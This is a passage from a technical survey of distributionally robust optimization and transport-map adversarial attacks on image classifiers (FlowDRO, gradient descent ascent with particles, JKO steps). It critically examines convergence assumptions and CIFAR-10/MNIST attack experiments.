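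| Several peaks | Finds one, often the nearest | Gives one destination per input | Can reach several, given enough time |
| Guarantee | Best destination if γ < 1/ρ | None for the trained network | Approaches p(v \| x), but perhaps very slowly |

For a few thousand test images and a γ below the threshold, pointwise ascent is hard to improve on. It needs no training and finds the best destination for each image up to a small numerical error. Above the threshold it is still a useful baseline, because a learned map that scores lower on the same inputs has not found the worst case.

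FlowDRO makes more sense when the engineer needs very many samples, or wants to move images without labels or access to the classifier's gradients. For example, the map used in the CIFAR-10 attack by Xu and colleagues takes only the image as input. The engineer still has to check the map on held-out data.

Noisy ascent is the natural choice for finding several failures for one input. With eight particles and 20 steps, it takes 160 classifier gradients per input, though a graphics processor can move the particles in parallel. To tell different failures from noise, the engineer can switch off the noise at the end and let each particle climb to the nearest peak. Particles that end at the same peak represent the same failure.

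### A different set of allowed shifts

All three constructions limit how far inputs move. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) instead limits how badly a generative model may fit the data. The generative model is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. Its training loss, J, measures how poorly it does this on the real data. The opponent may choose any distribution generated by a diffusion model with J at most ε.

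Apart from approximation errors, a limit on J also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the generated distribution. This divergence penalises a model for making ordinary data too rare, but allows it to generate inputs that P never produces. The reverse divergence, which is common in DRO, rules out such inputs.

To find the worst model, Wen and Yang maximise the average loss on generated samples minus μJ. They raise the weight μ when J is over the limit and lower it otherwise. They search with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that makes a sequence of random denoising steps more likely if it ends in a high-loss sample. Once trained, the model generates high-loss inputs directly from noise. Engineers can't trace these samples back to ordinary inputs, so they have no before-and-after pairs to inspect.

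The method was tested on renewable energy prediction, with the predictor and the diffusion model trained together. Across test sets from other regions and years, the mean squared error averaged 0.0163, compared with 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method and 0.0450 for ordinary training. On the hardest test set, the errors were 0.0509, 0.0879 and 0.0946, respectively. The experiment didn't include images, so it doesn't show whether the method would find realistic failures of an image classifier.

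The limit on divergence alone doesn't keep samples realistic. If a model generates ordinary data 95% of the time and something else 5% of the time, its divergence is at most −log(0.95), or 0.051, however strange the other 5% is. W2, by contrast, always increases as that 5% moves farther away. Wen and Yang therefore depend on the diffusion network to keep the unusual samples plausible, and someone would have to look at those samples to know whether it does.

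## How are the classifier and the map trained against each other?

To make a classifier robust, the modeller has to change it, and each change to θ also changes which inputs hurt it most. The modeller and the opponent therefore play the penalised game

min over θ, max over T, of L(θ, T) = E_{x∼P}[ ℓ(θ, T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ) ]

Let φ(θ) be the highest score the opponent can reach against θ. The modeller wants φ(θ) to be small, but evaluating it requires the opponent's best map for that θ.

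### Solving for every input first

The older approach, which Sinha and colleagues used in WRM, has two loops. The inner loop holds θ fixed and searches for the best destination v*(x) for each input x in the batch. The outer loop then updates θ once, and the inner loop starts again.

The outer step needs the slope of φ. If every input has a unique best destination, as it does when γ is below 1/ρ, the slope has a simple form:

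∇φ(θ) = E_{x∼P}[ ∇_θ ℓ(θ, v*(x)) ]

The modeller can treat the moved inputs as ordinary training data. Changing θ also shifts the best destinations, but this doesn't affect the slope, because a small move away from the maximum barely changes the score.

If the inner loop takes 20 steps, each update to θ requires first computing 20 gradients at every input in the batch. Early in training, much of this work is wasted on finding precise destinations for a classifier that is about to change. Cheng and colleagues also raise the earlier objections to pointwise search: it can stop at the wrong peak above the threshold, and it has to be rerun for new inputs.

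### One step for each player

Their alternative is gradient descent ascent (GDA), which has a single loop. In each iteration the opponent takes one step uphill and the modeller takes one step downhill:

T_{k+1}(x) = T_k(x) + η[ ∇_v ℓ(θ_k, T_k(x)) − (T_k(x) − x)/γ ]

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − τ E_{x∼P}[ ∇_θ ℓ(θ_k, T_k(x)) ]

Here η and τ are the step sizes. The first line is the ascent step that pointwise search uses, except that the search doesn't restart from x after each change to θ. With a finite dataset, the computer stores one particle v_i for each training input x_i and moves it a little further at each iteration.

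For example, suppose a forecaster predicts the same temperature θ for every day, and the loss on a day with temperature v is (v − θ)²/2. The records contain two days, at 1 and 5 degrees. Let γ = 0.5 and η = τ = 0.25, and start with θ = 1 and each particle at its recorded temperature.

In the first iteration, the slope of the loss at the second particle is 5 − 1 = 4. The particle hasn't moved yet, so nothing pulls it back towards its starting point, and it moves to 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6. The slope at the first particle is zero, so it stays at 1. For the forecaster, the average slope is ((1 − 1) + (1 − 5))/2 = −2, so θ rises to 1.5.

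In the second iteration, the loss pushes the second particle up with a slope of 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The movement penalty now pulls it back with a slope of (6 − 5)/0.5 = 2, so the particle moves to 6 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.625.

| Iteration | θ | Particle that started at 1 | Particle that started at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 6.63 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 6.97 |
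| Limit | 3 | −1 | 7 |

After 20 iterations, θ is within 0.02 of its limit and both particles are within 0.03 of theirs. (The final forecast of 3 is just the average of the records. The opponent has spread the two days apart without shifting their mean.)

The double loop would first solve for the best destinations against θ = 1, which are 1 and 9. The average slope at those points is −4, so the first outer step would move θ to 2. From then on, each outer step halves the remaining distance to 3, and seven steps bring θ as close to 3 as GDA gets in 20 steps. But with the same η, the first outer step alone needs about 21 inner steps to bring the second particle within 0.01 of 9.

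### A network that learns from the particles

The particles give destinations only for the training inputs. To move new inputs, Cheng and colleagues train a network T_ω alongside them. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Place a particle v_i on each training input x_i.
2. Draw a batch B of m inputs.
3. Move the particles in the batch by one ascent step, and change θ by one descent step using the average gradient over the batch. Leave all other particles where they are.
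4. Adjust the network's weights ω to reduce the matching loss, (1/m) Σ_{i∈B} ‖T_ω(x_i) − v_i‖², using the particles' new positions.
5. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

The network learns the map from the particles. In the forecasting example, suppose the network can only draw a straight line. After the first iteration, it fits the pairs (1, 1) and (5, 6), and the line through them sends a day at 3 degrees to 3.5. By the end, the pairs are (1, −1) and (5, 7), and the line is 2x − 3. This is exactly the best map against θ = 3, so it also sends an unseen day at 4 degrees correctly to 5.

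The classifier trains on the particles, not on the network's outputs, so a poorly trained network doesn't make it worse. Someone who wants only a robust classifier can leave the network out. FlowDRO has no particles to copy, so it must pass the classifier's gradient back through the flow. Matching the network to particles requires only pairs of positions, so each network update takes less compute than in FlowDRO.

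For images, Cheng and colleagues write the network as x plus a learned correction. The correction's final layer starts at zero, so the network and the particles both begin with no movement. The network also receives the image's class label, because the direction that raises the loss depends on the correct answer. Using this map on new images therefore requires their labels.

One experiment ran the algorithm on 1,000 MNIST digits, with batches of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, to check that the three parts could train together. After a short warm-up, the classifier's slope, the particles' slope and the matching loss all fell steadily. The matching loss fell about as fast as the particles' slope, so the network wasn't falling far behind the particles it was learning to match. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, made all three quantities fall faster.

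Smaller batches leave more particles out of date. With batches of 100, each particle moves once every ten iterations, while the classifier changes at every iteration. Over 20,000 iterations, a particle takes 2,000 steps with batches of 100 and 10,000 steps with batches of 500.

Where neighbouring particles separate, matching by squared distance tends to give the network's outputs a lower loss than the particles it was trained to match. With the earlier cat classifier and γ = 5, gradient ascent takes a cat at 2.33 across the decision boundary to about −2.15, but a cat at 2.35 stops at about 1.12. A smooth network can't separate two inputs this close and will tend to send both towards the average, about −0.5. The loss there is 0.97, while the average loss at the two correct destinations is 1.27.

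### The main convergence theorem

GDA has converged when neither player can gain by a small change. A point is ε-stationary for a function if the function's gradient there has length at most ε. The main theorem of Cheng and colleagues shows that GDA reaches an ε-stationary point of φ within on the order of 1/ε² iterations, so halving ε takes up to four times as many. The theorem guarantees that some iterate is ε-stationary, but not necessarily the last one.

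The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the gradient of the loss changes by at most l₀ per unit of change in θ and v together. The second concerns the penalised score of a destination v, written here as h(v). Let h* be its highest value. The score satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ > 0 if

½‖∇h(v)‖² ≥ μ(h* − h(v)) for every v

The condition means that the score can be flat only near its maximum. A search that follows the slope can't get stuck at a local peak or in a valley, because the left side would be zero there and the right side would not. A score can meet this condition without being concave, as −(v² + 3 sin² v) does. Cheng and colleagues require the condition, with a single best destination, for every θ and almost every input.

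In the theorem, the map adapts faster than the classifier. With l = l₀ + 1/γ and κ = l/μ, the proof sets the particles' step size to η = 1/l and the classifier's to τ = 1/(40κ²l), so the particles' step size is at least 40 times as large. The number of iterations is of order κ²l/ε².

The proof has to deal with the fact that the classifier follows a gradient computed at particles that haven't reached their best destinations. The PL condition limits this error to at most κ times the remaining slope for the map. Cheng and colleagues then track the quantity

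φ(θ_k) + (φ(θ_k) − L(θ_k, T_k))/8

The second term measures the gap between the particles' current score and the best score they could reach. A step in θ can widen this gap because it moves the best destinations, but if τ is small enough, the particles' own steps narrow it by more. The whole quantity then falls in every iteration by an amount proportional to the squared slopes. If φ has a lower bound, the total decrease is limited, so the slopes must eventually become small.

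The PL condition also bounds how far the particles are from the true worst case. At the theorem's iterate, their root-mean-square distance from the best destinations is at most ε/l. The map is then close to optimal for the current classifier, but the classifier may be at a local minimum or a saddle point of φ.

The theorem's step sizes are very conservative. In the forecasting example, l₀ = 2, l = 4, μ = 1 and κ = 4, so the theorem gives τ = 1/2560. With that value, θ takes about 5,900 iterations to come within 0.02 of its limit, compared with at most 20 for τ = 0.25. Cheng and colleagues set τ equal to η in their image experiments, and say that the separation into fast and slow variables "could be a theoretical construct".

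The bound on the number of iterations also grows quickly as γ approaches the threshold. If l₀ and ρ are both 1, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises κ from 3 to 19 and multiplies the bound by about 28.

### Does the PL condition hold for large γ?

Below the threshold, the PL condition holds automatically with μ = 1/γ − ρ. Cheng and colleagues say their theory applies to all values of γ, which they present as an advantage over the double loop. But above the threshold they have to assume the PL condition, and it usually fails.

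If ρ is the tightest bound and γ is above 1/ρ, the loss curves upward by more than 1/γ at some point v. For the input x = v − γ∇ℓ(v), the score has zero slope at v but curves upward there in at least one direction, so v isn't a peak and the PL condition fails. Apart from degenerate cases, the condition also fails for all inputs close to x, so it can hold for almost every input only if P gives no probability to that neighbourhood. If P covers the whole space, the theorem in effect requires γ to be at most 1/ρ, where the double loop also works.

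With the cat classifier and γ = 5, the condition fails for cats between 2.34 and 2.66. The cats at 1, 2 and 3 happen to be outside this range. But if training makes the classifier slightly steeper, so that it gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.2x)), the range widens to 2.34–3.66, which includes the cat at 3.

It is hard to measure ρ for a deep classifier, but the MNIST experiment, which used γ = 8, allows a rough calculation. To stay below the threshold, the upward curvature of the loss must not exceed 1/8, which limits a logistic classifier's log-odds to a change of about 0.71 per unit of distance. Going from 99% confidence in the right answer to 1% would then take at least 13 units. If each of the 32 latent coordinates has a variance of about 1, two random digits are typically only 8 units apart. A classifier that separates digits well is therefore probably too steep to stay below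 the threshold, in which case the PL condition fails for any inputs in the affected regions.

Cheng and colleagues concede that the condition is "somewhat strong", but argue that it reflects how the movement penalty regularises the map. That effect weakens as γ grows.

They also suggest relaxing the condition so that it holds only on average over P, meaning that the map's overall slope is at least μ times its distance from the best map. This version fails for the same reason, because inputs move independently. If we change the best map only by redirecting inputs in the problem region to other points where their scores are flat, the overall slope is still zero, but the map is no longer the best one. A useful relaxation would have to apply only to the maps that arise during training.

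Without the PL condition, GDA may still converge, but a stationary map may not produce a worst-case distribution. Each particle starts at its own input and climbs, so with a fixed classifier the cat at 2.4 stops at the same lower peak as in pointwise ascent. GDA can run with a large γ, but the classifier may then train on particles much milder than the worst case.

### Giving the classifier the faster steps

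Cheng and colleagues also prove two results with θ as the fast variable, for the game in the opposite order, max over T of min over θ. The opponent chooses a distribution, and the modeller responds with the best classifier for it. The solution is a distribution on which even a classifier fitted to it does badly, whereas in the original game the opponent looks for inputs that hurt one particular classifier.

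The order of moves can change the outcome of a game. In matching pennies, for example, the player who moves second and sees the other coin always wins. But the two versions of the penalised game have the same stationary points, and the theorems are about finding those points.

The first result keeps the plain GDA updates but requires the average loss on the moved inputs to be strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward by at least μ in every direction. The loss on a single input doesn't need this property. For example, one data point can't determine several regression coefficients, but many varied points can. The condition can fail if a map moves all the inputs to a few places, so Cheng and colleagues assume that no map encountered during training does this. GDA then reaches an ε-stationary point in O(1/ε²) iterations, without needing the PL condition.

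The second result allows the average loss to curve downward in θ but replaces the opponent's gradient step. The opponent first finds the map T⁺ that maximises

L(θ, V) − E_{x∼P}‖V(x) − T(x)‖²/(2s)

over V, where T is the current map and s is below 1/ρ. It then moves T part of the way to T⁺, and the modeller takes a gradient step on the inputs as moved by T⁺. This is a proximal point method for the opponent only. The second penalty makes the search for T⁺ single-peaked at any γ, because it limits how far the map moves in one iteration.

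In this version, the interaction between the players adds upward curvature in θ to the modeller's objective, because when θ changes, the opponent adjusts its map and raises the loss. If this effect outweighs the downward curvature, again on average over the moved inputs and for all θ, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² proximal steps. Each step contains its own search, so the method is no longer a pure single loop. Cheng and colleagues propose it for theoretical purposes and use plain GDA in their experiments.

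Neither condition suits a neural network classifier. A strongly convex function has only one minimum. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not the classifier's outputs or its weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a unique minimum, the swap would have to leave θ unchanged, so all the units in the layer would need the same weights. Each 64-unit hidden layer in the MNIST classifier could then do no more than a single unit. The proximal version has the same problem, since its objective also depends on θ only through the outputs and the weight decay. Both conditions might still hold close to a particular solution, which would explain fast convergence in the last stage of training.

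### Theory for exact averages

All three results use exact averages over P. The proofs still work if P is the empirical distribution of the training data, so they cover particle updates that use the whole dataset in each iteration. They don't show how close the solution found from the training data would be to the solution for the full population.

The results also don't cover small random batches or momentum, both of which the image experiments use. They don't cover the matching network either. Even if every particle reached its best destination, the theorems would not bound the network's error on the training inputs or on new ones.

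### A regression test in two dimensions

To compare the two kinds of loop, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 points uniformly from a square with sides of length 2. The correct response was a smooth bump, highest at the centre. The model passed a weighted sum of the two coordinates through a fixed curve, and the loss was half the squared error. Both methods used all 200 points in each iteration and stopped when the slopes for both the model and the map were below 0.00001.

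With γ = 0.5, GDA and the double loop started from the same place and reached the same stationary point, GDA in 751 iterations and the double loop in 752 outer iterations. GDA computed the particle gradients once per iteration, while the double loop computed them 1,078 times because of its inner searches, so GDA saved about 30% of these computations. Each method also computed a gradient for θ in every outer iteration. If both kinds of gradient take the same amount of computation, the totals are 1,502 for GDA and 1,830 for the double loop, a saving of 18%.

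The saving is modest because the double loop was already efficient. Each inner search started from the particle's previous position and used BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. At first, a search took up to eight gradient evaluations. Later the average fell towards one, so the double loop behaved almost like a single loop. The comparison leaves out the extra loss evaluations BFGS uses to choose how far to move. The result was similar with γ = 1. GDA took 640 iterations and the double loop took 643, but the double loop again used more gradient evaluations in total.

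The step size for θ made more difference. The comparison used η = 0.4 and τ = 0.2. When Cheng and colleagues swapped these values, giving the model the larger steps, GDA converged in 373 iterations for γ = 0.5 and 315 for γ = 1, about half as many as before. Slow changes to the model seem to have limited the speed of convergence in this problem, and a larger τ might have helped the double loop just as much.

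In this test, the theory's assumptions may have been close to true. Cheng and colleagues computed the curvature in θ and found it positive in every case they observed, and the slopes shrank exponentially, as they would near a strongly convex–strongly concave solution. With a deep classifier, the inner searches may need many more steps, so a single loop would save more time, but they may also have several peaks, which could make a single loop less effective. The image experiments include no double loop for comparison, so they don't show how much time GDA saves there.

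### Updating the distribution itself

Zhu and colleagues approach the same game with the distribution Q as the opponent's variable. Like Xu and colleagues, they represent Q by a transport map, and they compute the worst case with a modified version of the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto (JKO) scheme. In its standard form, this scheme climbs a function J of distributions by repeating the step

Q_{k+1} = the Q that maximises J(Q) − W2(Q, Q_k)²/(2s)

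where s is the step size. If J is the penalised score from before, each step includes two charges for movement. One depends on the distance from P and stays in force throughout. The other depends on the distance from the previous distribution and only keeps the step from going too far.

Such implicit steps remain stable when s is large. In the forecasting example with θ held at 1, the particle that starts at 5 should move to 9. Gradient steps with a step size of 3 move it to 17, then to −7, and then even farther from 9. The JKO step with s = 3 moves it to 8, and later steps bring it closer to 9.

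The proximal method of Cheng and colleagues is similar to the JKO step, but it measures movement between maps, while the JKO step uses W2, which measures distance between distributions. If two particles exchange places, the proximal method counts both moves, but W2 is zero because the distribution hasn't changed. The JKO penalty for going from one set of particles to another is therefore never larger than the proximal penalty.

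Zhu and colleagues prove "global convergence guarantees" and bound the work needed to reach an approximate stationary point. In optimisation, "global" usually means that a method converges from any starting point, which is weaker than finding the global optimum. So, as with GDA, the modeller may end up with a classifier that is only locally good. Unlike the PL condition, the assumption behind their basic result doesn't restrict how the loss varies with the input.

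The JKO step is itself an optimisation over distributions. When a neural network represents the map, carrying out the step means training the network, and no theorem guarantees that training finds the step's true maximum. Zhu and colleagues tested neural maps on classification tasks and report that the classifiers trained stably and that the maps could generate worst-case versions of new inputs.

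## What do the generated images show about image classifiers?

An engineer can run a trained map on test images and see which of the altered images the classifier gets wrong. Xu and colleagues did this with FlowDRO in 2024 and reported a steep fall in accuracy. The fall is evidence about the classifier only if the altered images still match their labels. If simpler attacks could lower accuracy as much, the fall is not evidence that the map is useful.

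### FlowDRO against PGD on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They then trained three FlowDRO blocks against this classifier with γ = 10. The blocks worked in the 192-dimensional latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. The attack encodes a test photograph, uses the blocks to move its code, and decodes the result.

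For comparison, they attacked the same classifier with PGD, once with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2) and once with a limit on the largest pixel change (ℓ∞). All three attacks had the same average squared ℓ2 change.

| Test images | Accuracy | Risk | Risk ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.02% | 2.03 | 15.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 61.44% | 6.22 | 16.1 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 41.57% | 10.51 | 18.0 |
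| FlowDRO | 24.22% | 32.32 | 42.6 |

FlowDRO did the most harm on both measures, although its map moves a test image without using the labels or the classifier's gradients, both of which PGD uses.

The risks are high. A classifier that gave all ten classes the same probability would have a risk of 2.30, and VGG-16's risk on clean images is only slightly lower, even though it classifies 87% of them correctly. The most likely explanation is extreme overconfidence. If correct answers add almost nothing to the risk, the last column is the average loss on a misclassified image. A loss of 15.6 means giving the correct label a probability of about one in six million. Under FlowDRO, that probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The difference in risk reflects both how many answers were wrong and how confident they were, so accuracy is easier to interpret.

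### Was PGD at full strength?

Xu and colleagues describe the experiment without giving the size of the matched change, PGD's step size, or the number of steps or restarts, and without saying whether PGD changed pixels or latent codes. Their table suggests that the ℓ2 attack was weak.

Suppose PGD changed the pixels directly. The ℓ∞ attack usually pushes most pixel values to their limit, so it moves every image about the same Euclidean distance r. An ℓ2 attack with limit r could make the same changes, so it should be able to reach at least the same risk. But the ℓ2 attack reached a risk of only 6.22, while the ℓ∞ attack reached 10.51. Small differences in how far the images moved are unlikely to explain this gap, so the ℓ2 attack probably stopped well below the highest risk it could have reached.

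The classifier's overconfidence may be part of the reason. Cross-entropy is almost flat where a classifier is nearly certain of the right answer, so its gradient there is very small and rounding errors can make it inaccurate. The ℓ∞ version takes the sign of each gradient entry, which at least removes the problem of the gradient's small size.

The autoencoder is another reason for doubt. It compresses 3,072 pixel values into 192 numbers, so a decoded image differs from the original even if the map doesn't change its code. With a root-mean-square error of 0.03 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance would be 1.66. A good pixel attack that limits this distance to 0.5 usually removes nearly all of an undefended network's accuracy. If the matched change included a reconstruction error of this size, PGD should have reduced accuracy to far below 61%. Either the matched change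 was much smaller, or PGD was restricted in some way, such as having to search among latent codes.

A strong evaluation today would include AutoAttack, a set of attacks from 2020 that combines gradient-based methods with one that doesn't use gradients. One of its losses, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), depends on ratios between gaps in the classifier's scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it. This avoids the trouble with overconfidence. By this standard, PGD with undisclosed settings is a weak baseline. The comparison shows that FlowDRO can do a lot of damage to one undefended classifier, but it doesn't show that FlowDRO does more damage than a well-tuned pointwise attack.

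### Handwritten digits

Xu and colleagues also compared FlowDRO with the discrete method from robust hypothesis testing, using zeros and eights from MNIST. The target was a small convolutional network with 99% test accuracy. With both 200 and 500 training digits, FlowDRO produced higher risk and lower accuracy than the discrete method at the same or a smaller W2 distance.

FlowDRO, however, was optimised to produce images with a high loss under this particular network. The discrete method was designed only to find overlap between the two classes, using existing training points (Xu and colleagues then blurred the result with Gaussian noise). We should therefore expect FlowDRO to harm the network more.

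To see how the digits moved, the researchers trained three blocks with γ = 1 against LeNet, an early convolutional network, in a 16-dimensional latent space. They plotted the codes with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. The flow mostly moved digits from the edge of one class's cloud to the edge of another's. The first-order condition predicts this, because the slope of the loss is small deep inside a class that the network recognises easily. But t-SNE distorts the distances between clouds, so the plot can't show how far the digits moved or exactly where the network's decision boundary lies. Plotting each digit's movement against the network's original confidence would test the prediction directly.

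In the decoded pictures, most of the visible change was in the strokes, not the black background. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stroke changes having a larger effect on the classification. A simpler explanation is that the decoder has learned to produce digits on black, so almost any code results in a black background, regardless of what affects the classifier. Running the same attack on raw pixels would distinguish between the two explanations.

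The researchers also used the flow trained against LeNet for privacy, aiming to hide which digit an image showed. With the same amount of ℓ2 change, Gaussian and Laplace noise only blurred the digits slightly, while the flow turned a 0 into an 8. LeNet then named the original digit much less often. This is a success for privacy, because the original digit is gone. It is also a reason to doubt the same kind of result when it is presented as an attack, because LeNet is right to answer "8" if the picture now shows an 8.

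### The December 2025 experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested their jointly trained map on both datasets.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 32 | 256 |
| Training images for the map | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Batches | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hidden units per classifier layer | 64 | 512 |

The classifiers had two hidden layers and took latent codes rather than pixels as input. Cheng and colleagues first trained them on the full training sets, then continued training them against the moving particles.

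On CIFAR-10, as in the MNIST runs, the classifier's slope, the particles' slope and the matching loss all fell steadily. These declines show that training was stabilizing and that the network was learning to imitate the particles, but they don't measure how much harm the map does. With a tiny γ, the particles would hardly move and the classifier would make no more errors than before, yet all three numbers could still become very small.

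The evidence about the images is visual. For each of five classes, Cheng and colleagues chose the test image whose pixels changed the most. They drew a straight line in latent space from the image's original code to the code the map produced, then decoded points along it. The pictures gradually turn into something that resembles another class. Only the last picture in each row is an output of the map. The pictures in between show how the decoder renders interpolated codes, whereas FlowDRO's trajectories show the actual intermediate positions of its flow.

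The selection matters because each class has about 1,000 test images in both datasets. The image with the largest change is the most likely to have changed class, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a typical image.

The labels printed beside the pictures come from the initial classifier, before it trained against the map. By the end of training, the map had adapted to a later version of the classifier. A wrong label therefore shows that the image fools the initial version, but the final one may classify it correctly.

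To check whether the map generalises, Cheng and colleagues found the training image closest to each displayed test image and compared the two rows of pictures, which looked alike. Maps trained with batches of 500 and 1,000 also produced almost identical pictures, though batches of 100 led to some visible differences. This is reasonable evidence that the map sends similar digits to similar images.

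Cheng and colleagues report no accuracy or error rate for the moved images on either dataset, so their experiments show that the method trains and produces recognisable changes, but not how often those changes fool a classifier. One pass through the test set would measure this, along with the average loss and distance moved. A pointwise search from the same test codes would show how close the map comes to the best destinations.

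### When is an error real?

Both teams keep an image's original label after the transport map changes the image, and FlowDRO counts any other prediction as an error when it measures accuracy. This can go wrong in two ways.

| Does the moved image still show its original class? | Classifier's answer | Usual score | Proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original class | Correct | Correct |
| Yes | Another class | Error | Error |
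| No | New class | Error | Correct |
| No | Original class | Correct | Error |

The last row is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the image's class has changed but the classifier's prediction hasn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made small changes that altered an image's class according to human labellers, while models trained to resist changes of that size kept their original predictions. An attack that searches only for changed predictions will never find this kind of failure.

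To get the real number of errors, we subtract the third row from the usual count and add the fourth. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 17.35 percentage points lower under FlowDRO than under the ℓ∞ PGD attack. If PGD's changes leave every photograph's class intact, and the third row exceeds the fourth by more than 17.35% of the test images, then FlowDRO caused fewer real errors than PGD despite the lower accuracy.

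Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. Suppose that the earlier cat classifier has its decision boundary at 0, but photographs actually show cats down to x = −0.5. The classifier's only real mistakes are then on photographs between −0.5 and 0. With γ = 5, the best map sends the cats at 1, 2 and 3 to −3.90, −2.68 and 2.68. The usual score is two errors out of three, but the first two photographs no longer show cats, so the classifier made no mistake. This map can't reveal any of the classifier's real mistakes, because it leaves no cat between −1.78 and 1.78, and that gap contains the whole region where the classifier is wrong.

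With a loss that counts errors, the opponent would send those cats only as far as the boundary, where the classifier is still wrong. With cross-entropy, it would push them further. This fits the last column of the CIFAR-10 table, where the loss per error was about the same under PGD as on clean images but more than twice as high under FlowDRO. The moved photographs seem to have gone deep into regions that the classifier assigns to other classes, where a change of class is more likely. The higher loss doesn't prove that their class changed, since neural networks can also be very confident about images that show nothing recognisable.

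The discrete method is an even clearer case because, before the blurring, it moves a training 0 either to another training 0 or to the exact position of a training 8. In the second case, it produces the code of an 8 with the label "0". A classifier that is right about almost every ordinary digit will correctly classify this one as an 8, and the usual score will count that as an error.

### Giving the map the label

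Because the network of Cheng and colleagues takes the class label as an input, it represents a separate map T_y for each class y. If P_y is the distribution of images in class y and p_y is its share of the data, the maps maximise

Σ_y p_y E_{x∼P_y}[ ℓ_y(θ, T_y(x)) − ‖T_y(x) − x‖²/(2γ) ]

The label matters most for ambiguous images. Suppose half the photographs at x = 0 show cats and half show dogs, and let γ = 2. A map that depends only on position must move them all the same way. Moving them left raises the loss on the cats but lowers it on the dogs, so the best such map leaves them in place, with an average loss of 0.69. Label-conditional maps move the cats to −1.69 and the dogs to 1.69, which raises the average loss to 1.86.

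Despite their name, label-conditional maps are not constrained to preserve the label. T_y is trained to change images of class y so that the classifier rejects y, and turning an image into another class is an effective way to do that. Only the penalty on movement discourages this. An engineer could instead train a separate autoencoder for each class and search only among its codes. This would work as long as each decoder produced only images of its own class.

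The definition of distance also has to take labels into account. The set that Xu and colleagues define for classification limits only the W2 distance between the two distributions of images. If we swap the labels in a set of cat and dog photographs, the images don't change, so the distance is zero even though every label is wrong. FlowDRO avoids this in training because its penalty depends on how far each labelled image moves. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* fixes the definition by making the distance between two images infinite if their labels differ.

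### Distances in latent space

Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how different two images look. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values, although nobody would notice, while a good encoder gives the two versions similar codes. Cheng and colleagues argue that latent distance is more meaningful because the codes capture what an image shows, and a short step in latent space usually leads to another realistic image. An attack that changes pixels directly can consist entirely of faint noise that no camera would produce, but a decoder trained on photographs can hardly generate such noise.

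But this also makes it easy to change an image's class. In a smooth latent space, a short path leads from a 0 to an 8, and every image along it looks like a digit. A latent attack therefore tends to avoid unrealistic images, but more of its images have doubtful labels. It also misses real weaknesses, since a classifier that is robust to every change the decoder can produce may still fail on faint pixel noise.

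Latent steps of equal length can change an image by very different amounts, redrawing half of it in one direction and almost nothing in another. FlowDRO minimises latent distance, but Xu and colleagues matched their attacks on the ℓ2 change between images, which the flow wasn't trained to minimise.

If D is the decoder and E the encoder, an attacked image is D(T(E(x))). Comparing it directly with x mixes two effects:

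x → D(E(x)) → D(T(E(x)))

The first arrow represents reconstruction error and the second represents the change made by the map. VGG-16 scored 87.02% on x, but Xu and colleagues give no score for D(E(x)). If blurring alone had reduced accuracy to 70%, for instance, the map would be responsible for 46 points of the 63-point fall. The comparison with PGD may also understate the map's effect, because reconstruction error uses up part of the matched budget without targeting the classifier's weaknesses, while PGD on raw pixels could use its whole budget to target them.

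Cheng and colleagues avoid the first problem because their classifiers take the codes directly as input. The decoder only produces pictures for people to look at, so its blur can't cause a classification error. But encoding a decoded picture may not give back the code it came from, so a classifier could misclassify the moved code but correctly classify the picture that a reader sees. Encoding the displayed pictures again and classifying the results would show whether this happens.

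### Distributional attacks on robustly trained networks

Attacks that work directly on pixels do not use the autoencoder. In 2023, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* tested the W2 version of PGD on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models that resist pointwise attacks. These networks are harder to attack than an undefended VGG-16. The table gives their average accuracy under attack.

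| Attack | ℓ∞ distance, limit 8/255 | ℓ2 distance, limit 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W2, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W2, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

With ReDLR, the loss that stops changing an image once it is misclassified, the W2 attack reduced accuracy by another 12 to 14 points. Training these networks against equal changes to every image had left them more vulnerable when the attacker could divide the same budget unequally among the images. A later version of the study added CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and found consistent results.

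The label problem is much smaller here. The mean squared movement over the whole test set is at most 0.25, so if all 14.09 extra points under the ℓ2 limit came from photographs that had changed class, those photographs could have moved by a root-mean-square distance of at most √(0.25/0.1409), or 1.33. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that is about 6 brightness levels out of 255. Changes that small seem very unlikely to turn so many photographs of cats into photographs of dogs, so most of the extra errors are probably real.

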